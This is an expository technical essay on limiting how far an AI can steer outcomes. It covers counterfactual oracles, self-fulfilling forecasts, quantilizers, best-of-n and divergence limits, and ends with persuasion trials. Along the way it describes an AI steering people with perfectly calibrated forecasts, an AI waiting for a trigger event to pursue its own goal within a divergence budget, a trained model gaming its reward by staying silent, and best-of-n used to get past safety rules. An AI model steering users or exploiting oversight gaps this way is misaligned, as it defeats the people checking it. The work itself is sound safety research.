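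An AI that decides which tests to run, or which results to summarise, is in a similar position to the prosecutor, though its users may know much less about its methods than the judge knows about the prosecutor's. Whether its selective answers count as steering depends on what the honest baseline includes. The prosecutor has been honest if honesty only requires reporting results truthfully. But if it requires revealing everything relevant, the prosecutor has doubled the chance of conviction, and for an innocent defendant has raised it from 0 to 0.43, which is an infinite factor.

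### Forecasts that affect what they forecast

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, whereas the best site and the defendant's guilt are already settled when the answer arrives. Suppose the committee asks the AI which site the committee will choose, and reacts to every name as it does to site 5. Whichever site the AI names then has a 0.8 chance of getting the plant. All eight answers are correct, so n is 8, and allowing the AI to send only honest answers does not restrict it at all.

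Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle avoids this because it earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden. The reward might be −(f − o)², where o is the forecast and f is what happens. This is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose average is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. The Oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the forecast.

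This design allows answers of any length, and one session can include many questions, each scored separately. Its safety comes from the Oracle's incentives, so it doesn't need a limit on the number of bits. However, an automatic system must be able to score the answers without showing them to anyone. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the Oracle's answer stays hidden.

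Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits, with feedback only on forecasts that nobody read.

The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would earn 6, it correctly forecasts 6. People then read the forecast, and the company earns

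0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A forecast of 10.5 would have come true on publication, because it solves p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p. Both 6 and 10.5 are therefore candidates for the honest answer. The first is accurate if nobody reads the forecast, and the second if people do. Publishing 6 raises the company's profit by 1.8 and publishing 10.5 raises it by 4.5, so in this case the forecast that proves accurate when published also has more influence.

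*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects to counterfactual answers because their readers know the premise is false. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn would agree. Someone mainly worried about steering might still prefer the counterfactual forecast, since the Oracle gains nothing by choosing it for its effects.

A question is top answer preserving if giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose an oracle has to name which of the same companies will earn most, and it publishes the profit that company would have earned if nobody had read the answer. Naming the second company raises its profit from 24 to 31.2, above the first company's 25, so the answer is correct. The same is true of every company that would have earned at least 20, so there are six correct answers. If publication added only 4% to profits,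 the second company would reach 24.96 and the first would remain the only correct answer, so the question would be top answer preserving.

### Several consistent forecasts, or none

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that most work on rewarding honest forecasts assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have heard it.

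In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so an AI limited to honest forecasts can make a run nine times as likely by choosing 90% over 10%. If the AI chose uniformly among the three, the average probability of a run would be 0.53. Multiplying that by three gives a ceiling of 1.6, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

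Rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which forecast the AI gives. If the score is the squared error, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, so an AI that cares only about its score has no reason to avoid the forecast that causes a run.

The forecaster may not even have a reason to be honest. Suppose that a forecast of p makes an event's actual probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 60% matches the probability it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% has a lower expected squared error, 0.2, so the forecaster scores better by claiming to be certain, which also raises the event's probability from 60% to 80%.

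Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what then happens. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that bring the two as close together as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that no score can do this in general when there are more than two outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues build the same standard into the Scientist AI as a consistency condition. Let Q(y | x) be the predictor's probability for y given x. The system should release the value q only if

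q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The "do" means that the predictor treats the release as an outside intervention and works out its consequences, without inferring anything from the system's choice of that value. The condition therefore requires the forecast to still match the predictor's prediction after the predictor accounts for the forecast's publication.

Several values may satisfy the condition, as with the bank, or none may. Suppose the central bank rescues any bank whose forecast risk of a run is above 50%. The chance of a run is 80% if the forecast is 50% or less and 10% if it is higher, so no forecast matches the chance that results from it. Bengio and colleagues let the system release a value that comes as close as possible, which here is 50%, even though the true chance is then 80%.

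When several values are consistent, a program outside the predictor chooses among them by written rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the value with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which would select 10% for the bank. The predictor only estimates what would happen if the system released 10%, 60%, or 90%, and each of those questions has one answer.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range. In the main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. If the oracle refuses to answer, her chance is 0.4. To build the range, the oracle starts from 0.4 and adds the chance that would result from announcing it. It then keeps adding the results of every announcement the range already allows until nothing new appears. Here the final range runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and the founder's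 chance stays within it whichever part she acts on.

An alternative rule includes all the self-fulfilling values and reports 0.1 to 0.9. In Heitzig's model of the founder's reactions, hearing this range gives her a 0.41 chance of success, while the narrower range gives her about 0.22. The oracle has no choice about what to report under either rule, but the designers nearly double her chance if they choose the rule with the wider range. Heitzig accepts this kind of influence because people consult oracles to be influenced by the answers.

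### Steering with accurate forecasts

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how far an AI could steer without making a wrong forecast. A number goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct.

An AI that wants the number to reach 10 can forecast a rise with 75% probability whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Compared with always forecasting 50%, this raises the chance of ten rises in a row from about 0.1% to 5.6%, a factor of 58. Anyone checking the forecasts against the results would find them perfectly calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 75% happen 75% of the time.

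Bengio and colleagues therefore require more than accuracy from an honest predictor, which they define as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Its answers must depend only on its initial assumptions, the kinds of model it can represent and its data, and not on any preference about what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example if it recommends site 5 because the available surveys mistakenly show that the ground there is firmest.

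For the moving number, having no preference means treating mirror-image futures alike. A predictor that gives a 75% chance of a rise at 7 must give a 75% chance of a fall at −7. The AI that steers towards 10 forecasts a rise in both places, so it breaks this rule. An AI that steers towards 0 doesn't, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the situation has.

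### The case for a predictor with no stake

The Scientist AI is supposed to get this kind of honesty from its training. Its developers would label most text as something a person said, not as a fact. "The Earth is flat" would be recorded as a claim by a particular source, and the predictor would have to judge separately whether it is true. This trains it more to work out the facts behind what people say and less to imitate them.

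The predictor is trained to give the probability that Bayes' rule yields from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. Nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause. This also rules out comparing saved versions by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and records of those effects may enter the data for a later training run.

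Training never reaches the target exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if it would exceed their threshold for added harm over the whole deployment, even with the rule for withholding harmful predictions. They group predictors by their *training loss*, which measures how far they are from the target, and prove that

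P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the predictors are random. Training can multiply that share within a group by at most C. The product RC therefore bounds the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, and this bound has the same form as the steering bound, with random predictors as the baseline. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million.

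Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that would make them all is 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

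The errors might well be related. A predictor that wrongly classed flattery as harmless could pass all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake, and the share of predictors with that error might be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that a mistake with such broad effects would tend to raise the training loss and put the predictor in a different group. This helps only if dangerous predictors are also rare in that group, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

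The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by coincidence. Nobody can calculate either number directly yet. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The argument also requires that nobody chose the initial assumptions or data to produce a particular effect. The ideal predictor must itself be safe when it operates with the withholding rule, so the data must contain enough information about the relevant dangers. To establish accuracy, the argument assumes that enough computation brings the predictor close to its target and that the predictor interprets plain statements as people intend. Bengio and colleagues concede that a predictor might have internal knowledge it can't express in words.

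The argument also concerns only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover every lie. In the plant example, a single false answer is enough to get the plant built at site 5.

### What honesty leaves unlimited

If all of this works, a certificate with an honest answer as its baseline assures people that the AI is faithful to the truth as far as its data allow. It does not limit the effects of a true answer. Suppose a saboteur who can choose the plant's site asks which of the 1,000 sites lies above the unmapped cavity, and the AI knows. An honest answer raises the saboteur's chance of getting the plant built there from 0.001 to 1. That is 1,000 times the chance under the best blind plan, but the factor is 1 when the baseline is an honest answer. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their argument, and the Scientist AI needs its separate withholding rule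 because releasing an honest prediction can still cause harm.

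## A typical human answer

If the saboteur asked a human consultant where the cavity was, the consultant probably wouldn't know, and one who did might refuse to say. So an AI that reveals the location leads to a very different outcome than a consultant's answer would, even though it tells the truth. This comparison suits people who already accept the risks of human advice and want to know how much risk an AI would add.

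The baseline Q is how often people of a chosen kind, such as qualified geologists, would send each message in reply to the same question. A message m counts as log2(1/Q(m)) bits, however long it is. A one-page reply that half of all geologists would give counts as 1 bit, while a single word that one geologist in a thousand would give counts as about 10 bits.

In the plant example, let the human adviser name site 5 with probability 0.01. The clerk passes on the adviser's answer as if it came from the AI, so the committee reacts to each name as before, and the baseline probability of F is

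0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0278.

An AI that always names site 5 raises this to 0.8, about 29 times the baseline. Its largest ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, which is 6.6 bits although the message has only 3. The ceiling is 2.78, which is uninformative, and if no human adviser would ever name site 5 there would be no ceiling at all. A human baseline is therefore useful only when something keeps the AI's choices close to human ones. If the AI's largest ratio is 4, it can name site 5 at most 4% of the time, and the probability of F is at most

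0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.051.

Someone who knew the baseline probability but not the response table would calculate a ceiling of 4 × 0.0278, or 0.111.

### Picking from what people would say

A quantilizer keeps the ratio small by picking at random from the best fraction q of human answers. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent that maximises its goal, such as one that trades stocks to make as much money as possible, even if that crashes the market.

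Suppose site 5 ranks first under a quantilizer's goal, and q is 0.25. The best quarter of human answers then consists of the 1% that name site 5 and the 24% that name the next-best sites. The quantilizer names site 5 with probability 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which brings F to the 0.051 calculated above. With q = 0.01, it would name site 5 every time.

Hardly any two people would write a long text in the same words, so a quantilizer writing long text has to vary its wording about as much as people do. If human answers were spread evenly over 10^30 possible texts, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would spread its answers over the best quarter of them.

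Taylor also proved that, for a given largest ratio, no other strategy can guarantee better results when the stated goal leaves out some costs. Carey notes that this requires a limit on how much the goal underestimates an answer, though it may overestimate one freely, and that the human examples must not have large hidden costs on average. The designers can therefore leave a danger out of the goal only if people's behaviour shows the AI how to avoid it.

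Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, giving each agent a flawed goal. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and earned reward for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to stay upright and move along. An agent that maximised the flawed goal leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true goal in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in one game, with q = 0.01, and slightly trailed it in the other two.

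*Best-of-n selection* is a simpler method that language-model developers already use. It draws n answers from the baseline and sends the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. Let a be the probability that a baseline answer scores no higher than m, and b the probability that it scores lower. If no two answers have the same score, then Q(m) = a − b, and best-of-n sends m with probability

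a^n − b^n = (a − b)(a^(n−1) + a^(n−2)b + ... + b^(n−1)) ≤ n × Q(m).

The second bracket has n terms, each at most 1, so the largest ratio is at most n. In the plant example, n = 4 and the method picks site 5 with probability 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%, slightly less often than the quantilizer does.

Best-of-n also connects the human baseline to counting bits. If the committee pays four geologists to write a report each, and the AI only chooses which report the committee reads, the AI's choice is a 2-bit message. A random choice would give the committee an ordinary geologist's report, so the random and human baselines are the same, and the factor is 4 however long the reports are.

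This holds even if the AI knows the state of the world and chooses the report to bring about F. It can succeed only if at least one of the four reports would lead to F, and the chance of that is at most four times the chance for a single report. In the example of the lock with eight possible codes, suppose four people each write down a random guess and the AI, which knows the code, picks one. It can open the lock only if someone guessed the code, which happens 41% of the time, below the bound of 50%. The bound holds only if the geologists write without the AI's influence and the committee doesn't see the rejected reports.

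A small n already gives much of the benefit. Beirami and colleagues prove that, by the score used for selection, the selected answer beats a single baseline answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 99. Raising n from 4 to 99 therefore gains at most 19 percentage points but makes the factor about 25 times as large. They also note that attackers use best-of-n to get past models' safety rules, which works because a large n can make a rare answer likely.

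### Limiting the average instead of the largest ratio

Developers who keep a language model close to a baseline often limit its average divergence rather than its largest ratio. The average divergence is

D = Σ w(s) A(m | s) log2(A(m | s)/Q(m | s)),

summed over all states and messages. An AI that names site 5 in 4% of its answers, where people would in 1%, has a largest ratio of 4, or 2 bits, but an average divergence of only 0.04 bits. It departs from human behaviour in few of its answers, so the average stays small.

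The difference between the two measures matters when we want an upper limit on the probability of F. If we allowed an average divergence of 2 bits in the plant example, the AI could name site 5 about 45% of the time and raise that probability to 0.37. With a largest ratio of 2 bits, it could raise it only to 0.051.

To find the ceiling in general, let p0 be the baseline probability of F and p its probability under the AI. Write down everything relevant that happens in each case: the state, the message, and whether F occurs. The two cases share the probabilities of the states and the response table, so they differ only in the choice of message, and the divergence between the full records is D. We can split this into the divergence in whether F occurs and the average divergence that remains once we know whether it did. The second part is never negative, so the first part is at most D:

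p log2(p/p0) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − p0)) ≤ D.

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which states that discarding information can't increase the divergence between two distributions. Solving it for p gives the ceiling.

| Baseline probability of F | Ceiling with a largest ratio of 1 bit | Ceiling with an average divergence of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0278 | 0.0556 | 0.37 |
| One in a thousand | Two in a thousand | 0.17 |
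| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.07 |
| One in a billion | Two in a billion | 0.04 |

An AI can reach the 7% in the third row if, in 6.8% of cases, it sends the message that causes F, and otherwise answers as people do. People send that message with a probability of one in a million, so the AI makes it about 68,000 times as likely. That is 16 bits each time the AI sends the message, or about 1 bit averaged over all its answers.

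Making F rarer under the baseline hardly lowers the ceiling, because the number of bits needed for a rare message grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. The baseline probability of F would have to be about 3 × 10^-33 to bring the ceiling down to 1% with an average divergence of 1 bit.

Bostock's LessWrong post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL Divergence* (2024) makes a related proposal, which is to run a powerful, untrusted model beside a weaker, trusted one and mix their outputs so that the divergence from the trusted model stays below a set amount. The data-processing inequality then limits how far the future can diverge from what the trusted model would have caused. Bostock prefers this to counting the bits in an answer, because a doctor choosing between two drugs needs only 1 bit of advice but would find a full sentence easier to use. A long sentence can still differ very little from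 what the trusted model would have written.

The post also concedes that the probability of a catastrophe grows linearly with the allowed divergence and falls only slowly as the trusted model gets safer. When p0 is very small, the main term in the inequality is p log2(1/p0), which suggests

p ≈ D/log2(1/p0).

Marklund and colleagues use the same approximation. For a baseline of one in a million, the exact ceilings are 0.9% for 0.1 bits, 6.8% for 1 bit, 13% for 2 bits and 55% for 10 bits. Bostock's claim is therefore roughly right over this range. But the approximation gives 5% for 1 bit, below the exact 6.8%, so a certificate should use the exact inequality.

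One commenter on the post objected that a penalty based on logarithms makes even enormous improbabilities look small. The commenter would instead let the untrusted model choose freely among the trusted model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%. The commenter argued that if the trusted model never had more than a 1% chance of killing someone, no deadly action would be left. This is true only if the deadly actions are among the least likely ones. If the trusted model chooses among 1,000 equally likely actions and five are deadly, the rule removes 20 actions and may leave all five, so the untrusted model could pick a deadly action every time.

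A limit on the average also gives weak protection when the AI's score contains large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that it doesn't solve the problem of *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that extremely large ones are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a flawed score gives a million points to one bad answer, which people would send once in 10^12 replies. With an average divergence of 1 bit, an AI can send that answer about 3% of the time and gain about 30,000 points on average. If the largest ratio were limited to 2 instead, the answer would add only two millionths of a point.

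The method that produced the divergence therefore matters as much as its size. Best-of-4 has an average divergence of at most 0.92 bits. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula behind this figure gives an upper limit, although earlier papers had assumed it gave the exact value. Someone who knew only the 0.92 bits would have to allow that an event with a baseline probability of one in a million might now have a probability of 6%, but knowing that the method was best-of-4 would lower that limit to four in a million. *Rényi divergences* lie between the average divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for them under best-of-n, where the largest ratio is n, and these limits rise towards log n as the order increases.

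Some training methods keep the average divergence low without an explicit limit. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, with training on examples. Among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones that diverged little from the original model on that task. This helps a model keep its earlier skills, but even with a low average, the model can still give a rare and very unusual answer.

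### When the AI has to learn how people answer

Nobody can list how often geologists would send each possible reply, so in practice the baseline for a quantilizer or a divergence limit has to be a model that imitates people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

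Their simplest point is that average divergence has no *triangle inequality*. With ordinary distances, two places each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart. Suppose, though, that human advisers never name site 5, but the imitation names it 1% of the time. The humans' divergence from the imitation is 0.015 bits. An AI that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the humans is infinite because it sometimes names site 5 and they never do.

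The largest ratio does allow a chain of comparisons, because the factors multiply. If the AI makes no message more than 4 times as likely as the imitation does, and the imitation makes none more than 5 times as likely as people do, the AI makes none more than 20 times as likely as people do. But the factor of 5 is hard to establish. Training penalises an imitation heavily for giving a very low probability to something people actually say, but only lightly for giving a small probability to something they never say. The steering bound must rule out the second error. If people name site 5 in 1% of answers but the imitation does so in 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 names it 20% of the time. F then has a probability of 0.176, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.111.

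Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how a careful imitation can make this error in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a theory of how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each theory has a slightly longer variant in which people behave the same way until some event first happens, then start pursuing the AI's goal. The two theories make identical predictions until that event, so no amount of earlier data can separate them.

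The imitator therefore has to give the second theory some weight, which depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the event, the goal and the change of behaviour. If the description takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives the theory a probability of at least about one in a billion. An AI with an average-divergence budget of 30 bits can then wait for the event and pursue its goal with certainty from then on, even if no human would ever do so.

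More data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but simple new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

A limit on the largest ratio would restrict the AI more tightly in this example. If the imitator gives the change of behaviour a probability of one in a billion, a largest ratio of 2 allows the AI at most two in a billion, while an average divergence of 1 bit allows about 4%. But the imitator might give the change a much higher probability even if people would never behave that way, so this limit also depends on the imitator not overestimating how likely the change is.

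To see whether the problem appears in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitation of human text. The AI received more reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. They limited the AI's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

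With the larger budget, the AI learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. Silence was unlikely from a teacher at first, so the AI used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. With the smaller budget, the AI did this less reliably.

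Another language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat AI 85% of the time and over the 20-nat AI 89% of the time. Silences were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

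They also argue that the imitation overestimated how often people behave like this. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt, though they did not measure it, that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's friendly remarks with silence. The experiment used one fairly weak model and a harmless failure, and Mixtral is not the theorem's ideal imitator. But the experiment does show a trained AI finding a simple pattern that its imitation of people gives a high probability of continuing.

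The proposed remedy is a deliberately pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of theories that still fit the data well and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. For example, one theory might predict that people name site 2 with probability 0.6 and site 3 with probability 0.4, while another predicts 0.5 for site 2, 0.47 for site 3 and 0.03 for site 5. The imitator then uses 0.5 for site 2, 0.4 for site 3 and zero for site 5. These add up to 0.9, so it asks a human for help the remaining tenth of the time.

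If the true theory of human behaviour is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something. An AI that is at most 4 times as likely as the imitator to give any answer is then also at most 4 times as likely as real people to give it, whenever the AI answers without asking for help. Cohen and colleagues show that admitting more theories can make the true theory as likely as desired to stay in the set. This also leads to more requests for help, though they become rarer over time.

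Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of theories, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. For a single important decision, paying several geologists to write reports avoids the problem, because the reports come from real people and no model has to learn a distribution.

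### Whose answers count

The baseline depends heavily on which people are chosen. If one adviser in ten works for the owner of site 5 and names that site half the time, while the rest name it 1% of the time, then site 5 appears in 5.9% of answers. The baseline probability of F rises from 0.028 to 0.066, and a factor of 4 gives a ceiling of 0.26.

A factor of 4 also lets an AI always behave like any group that makes up a quarter of the chosen people, and a factor of 10 lets it always behave like the least honest tenth. An operator who widens the group to make the baseline more representative may therefore be adding the people a malicious AI would gain most from imitating. A narrow group of trusted experts gives a tighter bound but provides fewer people to learn from. Cohen and colleagues require only that the people reliably avoid the particular outcome in question, which is less than complete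 trust.

The ceiling is useless if harm is already common in human advice. Clinicians working without AI in the earlier experiment failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. Four times that is 124%, so even a fairly strict limit of four on the ratio would allow an AI to cause the failure in every case. For harms like this, a certificate would have to require the AI to do better than people, and a bound on steering can't establish that.

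Human advisers also make mistakes independently, while copies of one AI may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten committees consult a quantilizer that names site 5 in 4% of its answers. If a single random draw decides the answer for all ten, they will all hear "site 5" together 4% of the time. Ten independent human advisers, each naming site 5 1% of the time, would all name it only once in 10^20 times. The factor of 4 applies to each committee separately, not to all ten at once, so the operator should make a separate draw for each committee.

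A purely human answer is also becoming harder to define. Many people now write with the help of AI, and a model trained on recent text learns partly from other models. If those models already steer their readers, that steering becomes part of the baseline and is no longer counted.

### AI and human persuaders in a large trial

So far we have assumed that the response table is the same for the AI and the human adviser, with the clerk passing on both answers. Persuasion trials drop this assumption and compare what people do after talking to an AI with what they do after talking to a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion.

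In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had weeks of notice and could earn cash bonuses for being persuasive.

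| Compared with | Shift this conversation produced, in points | Further shift produced by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated chat | 0 | About 13 |
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's measured influence is therefore about 13 points if the person would otherwise not have discussed the subject, and about 4 if they would otherwise have talked to a very well-prepared debater. A typical human adviser, who is trying to help and not to persuade, might shift people less than any of these groups.

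Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. Opponents were therefore between 1.4 and 2 times as likely to change sides after talking to the AI as after talking to a human.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all groups this number predicted persuasiveness well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Making messages shorter therefore reduced the AI's influence, but the restricted AI still sent around 350 words per conversation, far too many for counting bits to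 give a useful ceiling on that influence.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to an AI, some to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity, and some had an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. With the fundraisers as the baseline instead, the AI's effect is 14.7 pence.

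Most of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. After four and a half months, they detected no difference between the AI and the fundraisers in a new decision about donating. The fading gives no protection if F is a decision that people make immediately and can't reverse.

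None of these averages is a ceiling on the probability of F. An average shift of 13 points could mean everyone moved by 13 points, or 13% of people moved by the full 100 and the rest not at all. The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied with the audience, from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the groups where it was statistically clear. The researchers told the AI to persuade by giving information about ten chosen policies. An AI with its own aims could look for the person, subject and message that would do most to bring about F.

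Even a trial this large can't reliably detect rare outcomes. The first two experiments included 6,489 conversations with an unrestricted AI, and an AI that caused a disaster once in 10,000 conversations could easily have caused none in that many.
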